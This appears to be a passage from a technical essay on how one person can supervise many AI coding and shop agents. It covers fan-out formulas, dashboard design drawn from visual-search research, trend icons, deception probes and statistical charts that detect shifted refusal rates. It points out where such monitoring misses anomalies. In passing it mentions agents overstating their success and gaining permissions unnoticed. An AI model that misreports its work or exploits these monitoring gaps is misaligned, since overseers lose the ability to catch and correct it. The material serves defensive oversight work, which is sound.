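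The formula assumes that the operator responds at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), who studied the supervision of several drones, added the time that a vehicle spends waiting for its operator. A vehicle may wait while the operator works out what it was doing, while the operator deals with another vehicle, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. If WT is the total wait for each intervention, the formula becomes:

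FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

For the coding agent, even short waits have a large effect:

| Wait per intervention | Calculation | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12/3 + 1 | 5 |
| 1 minute | 12/4 + 1 | 4 |
| 3 minutes | 12/6 + 1 | 3 |

In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, accounting for the time drones spend waiting for the operator lowered the predicted number of drones one person could handle by up to 67%. Most of the drop came from operators not noticing that a drone needed help. Even when the drones were highly automated and called on the operator only for exceptions, the number fell by 36%.

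A three-minute wait is easy to reach because agents finish at irregular times. Sometimes two or three need help together, and at other times none do. If run times and interaction times are exponentially distributed with averages of 12 and 3 minutes, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of 3.7 minutes for each of five agents, even though the supervisor is idle a fifth of the time. With three agents, the average wait falls to 1.4 minutes. Once these waits are included, the formula allows at most three agents.

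### When the problem does not announce itself

Fan-out assumes that the operator finds out about a problem sooner or later, because a robot stops or drifts off course, or a coding agent asks a question. A hidden anomaly gives no such sign. If an agent deletes the wrong files in the fourth minute of a 12-minute run and carries on, the supervisor will still record a neglect time of 12 minutes.

The formula also gives a higher fan-out when supervisors check less. If a supervisor approves every finished task after a 30-second glance, the interaction time is half a minute and the fan-out rises to 12/0.5 + 1 = 25. This supervisor almost certainly catches fewer anomalies, but the formula doesn't measure that.

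A better calculation also includes the time left to read work that no alert has flagged. The output rates discussed earlier suggest that a person reading without a break can keep up with about half of one working agent's output. Suppose the supervisor serves each agent for 3 minutes in every 15 and reads the rest of the time. With three agents, serving takes 9 minutes and leaves 6 for reading. In those 6 minutes the supervisor can read about 3 minutes of one agent's work, which is about 8% of the 36 minutes of work the three agents have done (12 each).

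| Agents | Minutes spent serving, of 15 | Minutes left for reading | Share of output read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 19% |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 8% |
| 4 | 12 | 3 | 3% |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 0% |

At a fan-out of five, the supervisor has no time to find anything that the agents or the software haven't reported. These figures are optimistic, because they leave out waits and assume the supervisor never takes a break. But they also assume the supervisor reads at random. A display that picks out the riskiest 8% of the output would make the same 6 minutes far more useful.

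A team that wants each person to follow more agents has to let agents run longer between interactions, shorten the interactions, or have software do more of the checking. Only more software checking helps with hidden anomalies, and it helps only with those the software can recognise.

### What a better display changed for developers

ParallelPilot is the closest test so far of how a display affects the number of coding agents one person runs. Its developers began by interviewing 14 people at their own research organisation who regularly used several coding agents at once. Eight said they typically ran three sessions in parallel, and most ran between two and four. Their individual maximums ranged from three to eight, except for one person who described delegating small, isolated jobs to 20 cloud sessions.

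All 14 people found coordinating and monitoring the agents a burden. One couldn't remember what they had told an agent by the time they got back to it. Another occasionally missed alerts while absorbed in one session. People stepped in most often in response to finished tasks, questions, errors and unexpected delays. Questions and errors needed an immediate response, but people missed them more consistently than any other cue. So even clearly signalled problems can go unnoticed when one person is following three agents.

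ParallelPilot extends a developer's existing tools with a planning screen, a logger and the dashboard of coloured cards described earlier. The planning screen shows which tasks depend on each other or would edit the same file. The logger saves each session at three levels of detail, from the raw record to a brief summary.

Long and colleagues then tested the system with 16 developers from the same company. Each developer worked on two small applications, one with ParallelPilot and one with GitHub Copilot alone, and had 20 minutes and six tasks for each. The researchers varied the order and the pairing of tool and application. Participants rated their experience on a scale from 1 to 7.

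| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents running at once (average) | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Tasks completed, of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling of control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Throughput rose by 63%, and participants ran about one more agent at their peak. The changes in the last two rows were too small to distinguish from chance. Participants also didn't find the agents' work much easier to verify. Nine saw no difference, four preferred ParallelPilot for this and three preferred working without it.

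The average peak of 3.25 agents doesn't establish a human limit, because the tasks and the developers' inexperience may have kept it low. Each application had two tasks that changed the same file and one task that depended on another, so only four of the six could start together without a conflict or a missing dependency. Most of the developers were also new to running agents in parallel. The researchers tested the whole system at once, so the gain may have come from the planning screen as much as from the dashboard.

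The study's main limitation for anomaly detection is that participants didn't have to review any code. The researchers checked that each completed task matched a real change in the software, but they planted no faults to notice, so a participant who approved everything would have scored very well.

Some comments suggest that participants may even have checked the agents' work less carefully. One participant described tending to keep moving forward and inspect the work less deeply. Another said they would focus less on what each agent was doing and more on overall progress. Remarks from a few people after a short session are weak evidence, but these fit the finding that participants noticed the agents' cues much better without feeling more in control.

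### Keeping each agent's state on the display

Because of these limits, the display must show the state of each agent so that the person doesn't have to remember it. Seven of the 14 developers interviewed already kept files that recorded what each session had decided and done, and some of them read these files to recover their place after an interruption.

For each agent, the display should keep at least the following in one fixed place:

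- the task, in the words the person used
- what the agent is doing now, and anything it is waiting for
- the last instruction or answer that the person gave it
- what has changed since the person last looked
- how long ago the person last opened its log.

The last item shows when an agent has been neglected. In the shop, the card for the agent with access to customer records might show that nobody has opened its log for 80 minutes. The display could also prompt the supervisor to check each agent after a set time, shorter for agents that can do more damage, so that the attention a dangerous agent gets no longer depends on how often the supervisor expects trouble.

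The card's description of what the agent has done should come from the agent's tool calls and their results. If the card repeats the agent's own account, it will be falsely reassuring when the agent overstates its success. Even a summary written from the log, as in ParallelPilot, could repeat a false claim from the log.

People who rely on a display to keep track of agents can lose some understanding of the agents' work. Two of ParallelPilot's participants said that when they worked without it, reconstructing what each agent was doing had strengthened their understanding. A third described using it as "giving up my internal representation". Someone who relies on the cards may know that an agent is stuck without knowing enough about its work to correct it. Long and colleagues therefore recommend giving people quick access from each summary to the code and decisions behind it. They also suggest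 setting the level of detail for each task, since a change to a database's structure deserves a closer look than a corrected typo.

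## Arranging the screen so that one unusual agent stands out

Fixed cards show the shop's supervisor the state of all 50 agents, but the supervisor still has to find the one that needs attention. How long that takes depends on how its card differs from the rest. People find a single red card among grey ones in about half a second, and adding more grey cards hardly slows them. If they have to compare details on every card, each extra card adds time, and they miss the odd card more often.

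The evidence comes mainly from laboratory experiments on visual search, in which a person looks for a target among other items, called distractors. Kosovicheva notes in *Guided Search 6.0 has been released* that it is still unclear how well such results apply to harder searches outside the laboratory.

### Feature search and conjunction search

*A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* (Treisman and Gelade, 1980) describes an experiment in which six people searched for a target on cards with 1, 5, 15 or 30 coloured letters. They pressed one key if they saw the target and another if they didn't. The distractors were always brown Ts and green Xs. In feature search, the target was a blue letter or an S, so a single property identified it. In conjunction search, the target was a green T, which shared its colour with the Xs and its shape with the brown Ts, so only the combination of colour and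 shape identified it.

Treisman and Gelade summarised the response times with a straight line, where N is the number of letters on the card:

response time = a + bN

Here a is the fixed time for things such as pressing the key, and the slope b is the time that each extra letter adds. In conjunction search, b was 28.7 milliseconds (ms) when the card contained the target and 67.1 ms when it didn't. This is roughly what one would expect if people checked the letters one at a time, because they would find the target about halfway through on average but would have to check every letter before deciding that it wasn't there. In feature search, each extra letter added only 3.1 ms when the target was there.

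Treisman and Gelade proposed that the visual system registers simple properties, such as colour and orientation, across the whole view at once, but that people must attend to objects one at a time to work out which properties belong to the same object.

The table applies these slopes to 50 tiles, one for each of the shop's agents. It also uses slopes that *Guided Search 6.0* (Wolfe, 2021) gives as typical.

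| What the person looks for | Added per tile, target present | Added per tile, target absent | 50 tiles, present | 50 tiles, absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One odd colour | 1 ms | 1 ms | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| One odd colour or one odd shape | 3.1 ms | 25.1 ms | 0.6 s | 1.8 s |
| A combination of colour and shape | 28.7 ms | 67.1 ms | 1.8 s | 3.8 s |
| A digital "2" among "5"s | 43 ms | 95 ms | 2.6 s | 5.2 s |
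| Detail so fine that each tile needs its own look | 150 ms | 300 ms | 8.0 s | 15.5 s |

The second and third rows extend Treisman and Gelade's lines from 30 items to 50. The other rows use Wolfe's slopes and assume a fixed time of 0.45 seconds. The last row is an illustration, based on how many places the eyes can look at in a second (three or four).

The last column matters most to a supervisor, because most checks find nothing wrong. Someone who scans the tiles once a minute makes 480 scans in an eight-hour shift. Those scans take about 4 minutes if the supervisor is looking only for one odd colour, half an hour if they are looking for a combination of features, and two hours if they have to inspect each tile individually.

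Slopes vary between experiments, but conjunction search takes much longer per item than feature search in all of them. *Measuring the Performance of Attention Networks with the Dalhousie Computerized Attention Battery* reports at most 2 ms per item for feature search and 46 to 51 ms for conjunction search. *Impact of active and latent concerns about COVID-19 on attention* reports 6.5 and 81.9 ms, respectively, in an online sample.

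A slow search also produces more misses. Treisman and Gelade's participants missed the green T on 8.2% of the cards with 30 letters, compared with 3.8% of the cards with fewer letters. In a second experiment, which used colours and shapes that were hard to tell apart, people missed 21% of the targets among 36 letters, excluding two participants whose miss rate on large displays stayed above 30%. Half of the cards contained a target, whereas serious anomalies would be much rarer in a fleet of agents, and people miss rare targets even in feature search.

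*Visual Search* (Wolfe, 2025) describes how an item with a unique, salient feature seems to grab attention whatever the observer wants to find. This is perhaps the most useful property of a single odd feature. If agent supervisors watch one log, as the Dundee camera operators watched their spot monitors, an odd combination of features on the overview will go unnoticed until somebody searches for it, but an odd colour might interrupt them.

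### How the eye chooses where to go next

Findings from the 1980s contradicted Treisman and Gelade's sharp division, as people often found combinations faster than the theory predicted. *Reaction time distributions constrain models of visual search* (Wolfe, Palmer and Horowitz, 2009) describes a continuum of slopes, from nearly zero to more than 25 or 30 ms per item.

Wolfe's Guided Search model explains the continuum. The visual system first extracts a coarse version of a few basic features from the whole view. It combines these with influences such as what the person wants to find, what they have recently seen and where such things usually are, to give each location a priority. Attention goes to the highest-priority location, then the next highest, moving about 20 times a second. Recognising an item takes more than 150 ms, so the visual system processes several at once. The search ends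 when the person finds the target, or when a signal to give up grows strong enough.

Wolfe (2020), in *Visual Search*, gives the example of someone looking for a T among 21 letters. If only seven letters are green and the person knows the T is one of them, they can mostly ignore the other 14, and each letter in the display adds 7 ms to the search instead of 20.

The shop's display could provide this kind of guidance through position, without using up a colour. Suppose ten of the 50 agents can change live customer records. If their tiles are scattered and the supervisor has to inspect every tile at 95 ms each, checking all 50 adds 4.75 seconds. If those ten always occupy the top row, checking only that row adds less than a second.

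Duncan and Humphreys proposed in 1989 that a feature guides the eye better as the target becomes less like the distractors, and as the distractors become more like each other. Wolfe considers these two rules a decent approximation, though features don't all behave alike. For a monitoring display, the rules imply that the designer should make everything normal look the same and make deviations look very different from it.

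### One colour for deviation, and nothing for normal

The simplest way to follow both rules is to reserve one colour for deviations and draw every normal tile in the same grey. Vargas (2015), in *Evaluating Skill-, Rule-, and Knowledge-based Design for Control Room Operator Level 1*, tested a similar design with 48 experienced control-room operators, who watched for faults in a simulated crude-oil process on one of three overview displays while doing a second task.

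The Calm Water display showed no mark for a gauge in its normal range. A deviation produced a coloured tag, which moved further from a centre line as the deviation grew. The Heat Map used coloured cells for current and past states, and the Visual Thesaurus used a different shape for each kind of gauge, with a coloured outline for its state. Operators detected deviations most accurately with Calm Water. They responded most slowly with the Visual Thesaurus, which also gave them the highest workload, although it helped them understand the plant in some ways.

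The three displays came from different design teams and differed in many ways, so the experiment can't show how much of Calm Water's advantage came from leaving normal gauges blank. But the participants were professionals with a second task to do, which makes the experiment more relevant to a supervisor than one that used letters on a card.

Copying Calm Water exactly would be risky for a display of agents, because a blank space might also mean that the monitoring software has crashed. The display should show when it last received data and treat an agent whose log has stopped as a deviation. It should also pair the colour with a second cue, such as the distance in Calm Water, for people who can't distinguish the colour. If the two cues always appear together, they don't create a conjunction search, because either cue is enough to find the unusual agent.

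Several details affect whether the colour works:

- The difference has to be large. People can detect a line tilted by half a degree if they examine it, but according to Wolfe the tilt must reach roughly 10 to 15 degrees before it guides attention. A slightly darker grey would probably fail in the same way.
- The important state should sit at the end of a colour scale. Orange items are harder to find among a mixture of red and yellow ones than among either colour alone, so an orange warning is a poor choice on a display that also uses red and yellow.
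- A deviation should add a mark. It is easier to find a tilted arrow among horizontal ones than a horizontal arrow among tilted ones, and more generally people find an added feature more easily than a missing one. A green tick that disappears when something goes wrong is therefore a weak signal.
- Colour suits an overview at the edge of the supervisor's view better than shape does. In one of Wolfe's demonstrations, a reader looking at a central star can notice a red spot further out than they can pick out an oval.

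Other bright marks compete with the reserved colour. ParallelPilot's blinking yellow cards suit a developer with three agents, but with 50 agents, several might be blinking at any time and could distract the viewer from a deviation. Research that Wolfe reviews found that when people search for one colour, an irrelevant item in another bright colour slows them more than an equally salient item with an odd orientation. Routine questions could go in a separate list with no colour of their own.

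### Why a second code can undo the first

Dashboards tend to accumulate visual codes, and an agent is harder to spot when the supervisor has to search for a combination of them. For example, a designer might give each kind of task a colour and mark errors with a hollow outline. A supervisor looking for payment agents with errors then can't search by colour or outline alone, because many tiles have the payment colour and others have hollow outlines.

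Practice may not help much. Two of Treisman and Gelade's participants searched for the same green T through 1,664 trials. They became faster at first, but even by the end of training, each extra letter added to their search time. The sample is small, and the researchers allowed that longer training might have worked, but relying on practice would be risky.

If the software has both facts, it can compute the combination and give it its own mark. Kaminka and Elmaliach tested a similar approach for robots that had to work together. In about 100 hours of experiments with up to 25 operators, they compared displays that treated each robot separately with one that showed the state of the robots' coordination. Operators completed tasks faster and with fewer failures when they used the coordination display. For coding agents, the equivalent might be a mark that appears when two agents are editing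 the same file, so the supervisor doesn't have to compare two lists of filenames.

Text on the tiles has the same drawback as fine visual detail. In his talk *Many Screens, One Human*, Wolfe shows an audience three streams of words at once, each of which spells out a message when followed alone, and then asks who can report all three. In his slides, he describes the difficulty as a bottleneck of attention and notes that watching many screens works if the stimulus is uniquely salient. A tile can hold a summary for the supervisor to read after turning to it, but 50 scrolling summaries won't show the supervisor which tile to read.

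### Changes that happen during a glance away

A person looking straight at a grey tile when it turns red will usually notice, because the sudden change produces a motion signal that attracts attention. If the tile changes while they are looking away, they miss that signal. The psychologist Ronald Rensink and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 1997 with the flicker task, which alternates a picture with an altered version and shows a blank screen between them.

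*Change Blindness Is Influenced by Both Contrast Energy and Subjective Importance* used a version of the task in which each picture lasts 600 ms and the grey screen between them lasts 100 ms. That short gap is enough to hide the motion signal. *Detecting multiple simultaneous and sequential feature changes* reports that people often need ten seconds or more to find the change, even when a whole object has disappeared. This failure is called change blindness.

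While a supervisor spends two minutes reading one agent's log, the other 49 go unwatched. If one of them gains permission to write to the live database in that time, a small label on its tile might change from "read" to "write". When the supervisor looks back, nothing shows that the label has changed. A flash at the moment of the change wouldn't help, because it would be over by then. The tile needs a mark that has to stay until somebody has looked at the change, and the mark should show the old state.

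*Proactive Supervisory Decision Support from Trend-Based Monitoring of Autonomous and Automated Systems* (Smallman and Cook, 2013) describes tests with displays of naval airspace. People who returned after an interruption did poorly at reporting important changes from a live display, and an instant-replay tool made them even worse. A display that extracted the changes automatically worked far better, although participants underestimated how useful it would be. These results are a good reason to give a returning supervisor a list of changes instead of a recording.

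Change blindness is another reason to keep each agent in a fixed position instead of sorting the tiles by deviation. *Attentive and Pre-Attentive Processes in Change Detection and Identification* points out that people can miss a change when many things change at once. If one agent rises to the top of a sorted grid, many other tiles shift, and their movement can hide the change that caused it. People also search repeated layouts faster than new ones, even when they don't notice the repetition. The list of alerts beside the grid can still put the largest deviation first, but it should re-sort only when the supervisor asks.

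But marks that persist can accumulate. Suppose each of the shop's 50 agents produces a mark every two hours, or 25 an hour in total, and each mark takes 3 minutes to clear. The supervisor can clear at most 20 an hour, so 40 are left after an 8-hour shift. If they belong to different agents, 40 of the 50 tiles are in the colour that was supposed to be unusual. The colour makes a tile stand out only while deviations worth a look are rare, and changing the layout can't reduce how often they occur.

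### Showing that things are getting worse

The best experiments on displays for many automated systems concern the Trendicon, a small icon that combines a reading with its recent trend. Smallman and Cook designed it for a manufacturer of process-control systems. They had seen that operators of industrial plants mostly watched live values, which crossed their alarm thresholds only after a problem had arrived. To work out where a value was heading, operators had to remember earlier ones, and some in the nuclear industry even printed their screens and wrote observed values on the paper.

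In a Trendicon, a black bar extends from a centre line to show how far the current value is from normal. A triangle points up or down to show the direction of the trend, and trails behind it show the speed. A thick outline appears only if the value is moving away from normal. The fill stays grey until the value reaches an alarm state, when it turns yellow or red. The supervisor can therefore look for thick outlines, which is close to a feature search.

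The designers' first experiment compared Trendicons with plain numbers and with trend graphs. Every participant used all three formats, with 4, 12 or 24 indicators on the screen, and tried to detect deviations before they became critical. Participants caught most problems before the critical point when using Trendicons, but mostly responded after it when using numbers or graphs. The designers estimated that participants could oversee roughly five times as many indicators with Trendicons and still respond before failures occurred. Participants had expected Trendicons to be less useful than they were, which suggests that supervisors' preferences are a poor substitute for testing the displays.

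The trend graphs already contained the trend, so making the information available was not enough. An upward line is bad news if the value is above normal, but good news if it is below. To find a worsening graph, a person has to combine the line's direction with its position, which makes it a conjunction search. A number shows even less. Suppose the normal value is 50 and anything from 95 up is critical:

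| Indicator | Current value | Change per reading | Readings until 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 0 | never, if it stays steady |
| B | 70 | +2 | 12.5 |
| C | 70 | −2 | moving back towards normal |

Only B is heading for trouble, but a display of values makes A look most urgent and B and C look equally urgent.

The second experiment tested this more directly. Twenty-four students (average age 21) played supervisors of robot vacuum cleaners. Each screen showed the energy use of 24 robots in a four-by-six array, with 3, 6 or 9 emerging problems. The screens were still images, to simulate a supervisor's occasional checks. Participants had to click quickly on the robot closest to a critical value, click quickly on the one that would become critical next, and carefully rank the next three to become critical.

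The four formats were the trend graph, the original Trendicon, and a version of each with an automatic forecast. The forecast fitted a straight line to the last ten readings and calculated when it would cross the critical threshold, with darker shading for earlier crossings. The trend graph with the forecast also showed the current deviation as a bar and faded the older readings. The Trendicon with the forecast displayed it in the triangle's border.

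People were more accurate with the original Trendicons than with plain trend graphs on all three tasks, and faster at ranking. With the augmented graph, which adds the computed forecast, they were faster and more accurate on every task than with the plain graph. They also did better with the augmented graph than with the original Trendicon on the second and third places in the ranking. Much of the benefit therefore comes from displaying the forecast and needn't depend on the icon. Adding the forecast to the Trendicon improved results on every measure except the time to find the current worst robot.

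The two formats with forecasts performed similarly overall. On the quick question of which robot would become critical next, participants were faster with the new Trendicon and about equally accurate, and extra problems slowed them less. That would make the icon a sensible choice for the overview, with the full graph one click away.

The results are encouraging, but the people who ran both experiments had designed the Trendicon, and the format had a patent pending. The manufacturer also helped fund the first experiment. The second experiment suited forecasts particularly well because each problem worsened at a steady rate and the researchers used a fitted straight line to determine the correct answer. There were also always several problems to find.

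An agent's behaviour is often less orderly than a robot's energy use. In the shop, a Trendicon could show an agent's spending, its number of failed attempts or the share of its file requests refused. It would not help with a deletion, because a single action takes the situation from normal to critical.

### Emojis, coloured tokens and swarms

One proposal for watching language-model agents is to use pictures instead of text, because people read too slowly to intervene within seconds or minutes, while vision can take in more at once and is better at spotting anomalies. This is true for the one or two dozen basic features that guide attention, such as colour, size and motion, but much less so for recognising objects, since people can recognise only a few at a time. Whether a picture helps therefore depends on which feature would mark the unusual agent.

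In an emoji log, each agent is trained or instructed to label its output with an emoji for what it is doing, such as a magnifying glass for searching, a warning sign for uncertainty or arrows for backtracking. On an overview of 50 agents, this gives every tile a different small picture. If the supervisor has to look at each one, a full check takes up to 15 seconds, during which about a quarter of the shop's agents take another action. The slow responses to the Visual Thesaurus are consistent with this. Like any self-report, the labels may also be inaccurate. Emoji would work better if software chose them from the tool calls and displayed them only for deviations.

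**Tokens coloured by probes.** A probe is a small classifier that reads a property, such as deception, from a model's internal activity. A demonstration interface for Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, colours each token by the value of a deception probe. A few strongly coloured words would stand out well on a page of plain text from one agent, but if every token has some shade, the colours become clutter. The proposal also includes showing two probes at once, with one setting the hue and the other the saturation. A token that scores high on both would be a conjunction target.

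Even a good probe would produce too many marks if it coloured single tokens across a fleet. Based on the totals in the TraceLab logs, coding agents produce about 19 tokens a second. If a probe wrongly marked one token in 1,000, each agent would show a false mark about every 53 seconds, and 50 agents would show almost one a second. The software would need to combine each agent's token scores into one value and mark the agent's tile only when that value was unusual. To use a probe, the team also needs access to the model's internal activity, which most users of a commercial agent don't have.

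**Swarm pictures** show each agent as a moving particle whose colour indicates its state, with lines connecting the agents that interact. A single reserved colour would stand out as it would on a grid. The movement is harder to justify. The supervisor has to keep track of which particle is which, and motion can no longer mark an unusual agent, because one moving item stands out only if the others are still. The lines may help with investigating how a mistake spread between agents, but they are mostly clutter when the task is to find one odd agent.

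The same proposal includes turning a model's internal activity into images or video. No single feature would obviously distinguish a worrying image from an ordinary one, so a supervisor would probably have to examine each image separately.

*AgentGUI*'s pixel-art office has a related problem, because it makes agents look like people at work instead of emphasising how they differ. Smallman and Cook warn about this kind of realism. In their earlier tests with military displays, people preferred realistic three-dimensional icons but identified them more slowly and less accurately than simpler symbols.

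No published trial seems to have tested whether people can find anomalies using any of the proposed encodings. A simple, fair first test would compare each encoding with a display of 50 grey tiles and one reserved colour, using the same underlying information.

### What layout cannot do

Every successful display described above depended on software that had already identified the unusual item. The plant's software had the normal range of each gauge, and the Trendicon's software had a rule for which direction was worse. If the shop's software can't detect that a deletion is unrelated to correcting a typo, the tile stays grey, whatever colour the designer chose for warnings.

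A supervisor catches an anomaly through the display only if the software marks it and the supervisor notices the mark. If the software marks 70% of anomalies and the supervisor notices 90% of those marks, the supervisor catches 63% of anomalies (0.7 × 0.9). A perfect layout would raise that only to 70%. To catch more, the software must better measure how far each agent has departed from its baseline, or the supervisor must spend time reading unmarked logs.

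A clean display may also discourage people from reading the logs, since 50 grey tiles look the same whether the agents are behaving well or the software has missed something. This is another reason to show how long ago somebody last opened each log, in small grey text that doesn't distract from the reserved colour.

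## Computing and drawing deviations that no single action shows

Software must compute a statistical signal, such as a doubled rate of refused requests, before a display can show it. The best-established methods come from factories and hospitals. A limit on each hour's count catches sudden jumps, and a running total of the excess over the expected count finds small, lasting changes sooner. Both methods need a good baseline, which is harder to get for an AI agent than for a machine because agents switch tasks and developers keep updating the models behind them.

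### What changes when there is no odd item to find

A doubled refusal rate has no single location on the screen, unlike the target of a visual search. The evidence for it builds up over hours or across many agents, so a change that is uncertain in the morning may be clear by the afternoon. The designer has to decide how long to wait before raising an alarm, and a shorter wait means more false alarms.

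The designer also has to decide where the result goes. A deletion belongs on the tile of the agent that made it, but a rate could go on the agent's tile, on a line that runs through the day, or on a chart that plots all 50 agents against their workload. Each position makes a different comparison easy. (How accurately people read such charts is a separate question.)

This section's example is one of the shop's agents, which takes 60 actions an hour. Suppose the permission system normally refuses 2% of them, an average of 1.2 an hour. The anomaly is that the refusal rate doubles to 4%, or 2.4 an hour.

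### Scoring how improbable an action is

The simplest measure of deviation is a score for each action, where p is the probability of that action in normal work:

score = −log p

Scores calculated with base-2 logarithms are measured in bits. An action that the agent takes half the time scores 1 bit, a refusal with a probability of 2% scores 5.6 bits, and an action with a probability of one in 10,000 scores 13.3 bits. Because probabilities multiply along a sequence of actions, software can add the scores to give a whole run one total.

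The probability of an action depends on what came before it. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes detectors that learn from normal logs alone, and one called LogGPT that learns to predict the next log entry from the preceding ones. An entry to which such a model assigns a very low probability gets a high anomaly score.

Improbable actions are often harmless, though. If the shop's agents have 50 legitimate kinds of action that each occur once in 10,000 actions, about 120 of the fleet's 24,000 actions in a shift will be of these kinds. Scoring single actions also can't show that the refusal rate has doubled, because each refusal still scores 5.6 bits. The average hourly total rises from 8.5 bits to 15.2, but somebody still has to decide when a total is too high.

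Research on agent logs has so far concentrated on single runs. According to *LLM4Log* (2026), most detectors that use language models split the log into sessions or windows, convert each into a form that a model can compare, and compute a score. *TraceAegis* (2025) needs only the inputs, outputs and order of an agent's tool calls, which an organisation can record at its network gateway without seeing the agent's prompts or reasoning. This makes it suitable for supervising commercial agents, whose reasoning may be encrypted.

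*TrajAD* (2026) reports that general-purpose language models struggled to tell anomalous runs from normal ones, and that a purpose-trained detector did much better. Few datasets contain anomalous runs, so the study used correct runs that had been altered. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.88 to 0.94 with a delay of 32 milliseconds. (F1 combines the share of anomalies found with the share of flags that were correct, and 1 is perfect.) Language models acting as judges scored up to 0.95 but took 556 to 734 milliseconds. These results also come from synthetic anomalies, which may be easier to spot than real ones. A detector that judges each run separately could also pass every run of the agent whose refusals have doubled.

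### A limit on each hour's count

To catch a changed rate, software can count the refusals in each hour and check the count against a control limit, the value beyond which it treats a rate as a deviation from the baseline. Walter Shewhart developed this kind of control chart at Bell Labs in the 1920s. It shows the counts in order, with a centre line at the normal average and limits three standard deviations (three "sigma") either side. For n actions, each with a probability p of refusal:

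average = np = 60 × 0.02 = 1.2

standard deviation = √(np(1 − p)) = √1.176 = 1.08

upper limit = 1.2 + 3 × 1.08 = 4.45

Counts are whole numbers, so the chart flags any hour with 5 or more refusals.

The usual estimate of false alarms assumes that counts follow a bell curve, which has 0.135% of its area above three sigma. A shift of 8 hours with 50 agents contains 400 agent-hours, so the estimate is about 0.5 false flags per shift. But small counts don't follow a bell curve, because they can't go below zero and have a longer tail on the high side. The exact binomial formula is

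P(5 or more) = 1 − Σ C(60, i) × 0.02^i × 0.98^(60−i), summed over i = 0 to 4

This gives 0.70%, or about 2.8 false flags per shift, which is five times as many as the bell curve predicts. The software should use the exact formula for rare events.

The chart is also slow to detect a doubled rate. At a refusal rate of 4%, the agent has 5 or more refusals in only about 9% of hours, so the first flag comes after 11 hours on average, which is longer than a shift.

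A fall in the rate can matter too, because an agent that suddenly meets no refusals may have gained permissions it shouldn't have. The lower limit for an hour is below zero, so an hourly chart can never flag this. For a shift of 480 actions, the lower limit is 0.4, so a chart of whole shifts would flag one with no refusals.

### Letting the evidence add up

The hourly chart forgets each hour as soon as it ends. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, carries the evidence forward:

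S = max(0, S + x − k)

Here x is the latest count and k is an allowance that the software subtracts each hour. While the agent behaves normally, x is usually below k, so S stays near zero. If the rate rises, S tends to climb, and the software raises an alert when S passes a threshold.

The allowance should lie between the normal average μ₀ = 1.2 and the changed average μ₁ = 2.4. For counts of rare events, the best value is

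k = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ln(μ₁/μ₀) = 1.2 / 0.693 = 1.73

At this count, the hour's refusals are equally likely under the normal rate and the doubled rate. One refusal in an hour is evidence for the normal rate, and two are weak evidence for the doubled rate.

The table follows an agent for seven hours, with an illustrative threshold of 5. The last column shows another kind of average, explained below.

| Hour | Refusals | Refusals − 1.73 | Cumulative sum S | Weighted average |
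|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.27 | 1.54 | 1.69 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.73 | 0.81 | 1.55 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.27 | 3.08 | 2.04 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.27 | 3.35 | 2.03 |
| 6 | 3 | 1.27 | 4.62 | 2.23 |
| 7 | 3 | 1.27 | 5.89 | 2.38 |

The hourly chart never raises a flag, because no hour has 5 refusals. The cumulative sum passes its threshold in hour 7.

It also provides two estimates that the display can print beside the alert. The change probably began after S was last at zero, which here was at the start of the table. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, estimates the new average as k plus S divided by the number of hours since S was last at zero. For this agent, that is 1.73 + 5.89/7 = 2.57 refusals an hour, or 4.3% of its actions.

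One favourable sequence doesn't prove that the cumulative sum is better. Lowering any chart's threshold makes it signal sooner but also causes more false alarms, so a fair comparison needs equal false alarm rates. The standard measure is the average run length, the average number of observations before the chart signals. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) describes choosing the threshold to achieve a desired run length when nothing is wrong.

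For the shop's agents, the hourly limit produces a false alarm about every 142 hours per agent. The cumulative sum with a threshold of 5, starting from zero, produces one about every 250 hours, yet it detects the doubled rate sooner, after an average of 8 hours instead of 11. Its detection time would be even shorter if its threshold were low enough to produce as many false alarms as the hourly limit.

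The advantage is larger for measurements that do follow a bell curve. These are the average run lengths from the textbook chapter:

| True change, in standard deviations | Shewhart chart | Cumulative sum | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 1.02 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

The Shewhart chart is slightly faster for large changes, so quality engineers often run it alongside a cumulative sum. A cumulative sum is also tuned to one size of change, through its allowance. Bourazas (2026) notes in the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* that the right allowance gives the shortest delay of any chart with the same false alarm rate, but only for the change it targets. A chart with a small allowance suits small changes and reacts slowly to large ones.

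The weighted average in both tables is the exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA:

z = λx + (1 − λ) × (previous z)

With λ = 0.2, the latest hour gets 20% of the weight, the hour before 16%, and so on. Starting from the normal 1.2, z rises to 2.38 in hour 7. This is above its long-run limit of 1.2 + 3 × 1.08 × √(λ/(2 − λ)) = 2.28, so it signals in the same hour as the cumulative sum. On a display, z has the practical advantage that the supervisor can read it as roughly the current number of refusals an hour, while S is a total of excess refusals that is hard to interpret without its threshold. If the shop uses the cumulative sum, each tile could show how far S has climbed towards the threshold, and take the reserved colour only when S passes it.

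### Agents with different workloads

An hourly limit of 5 refusals makes sense only if every agent takes about 60 actions an hour. In practice some agents run for days while others finish in minutes. A funnel plot puts the number of actions on the horizontal axis and the refusal rate on the vertical one, with one dot per agent. Around the normal rate p, it draws limits at

p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n)

The limits are wide for agents with few actions and narrow for agents with many, which gives the plot its shape. Compare two of the shop's agents:

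| Agent | Actions | Refused | Rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
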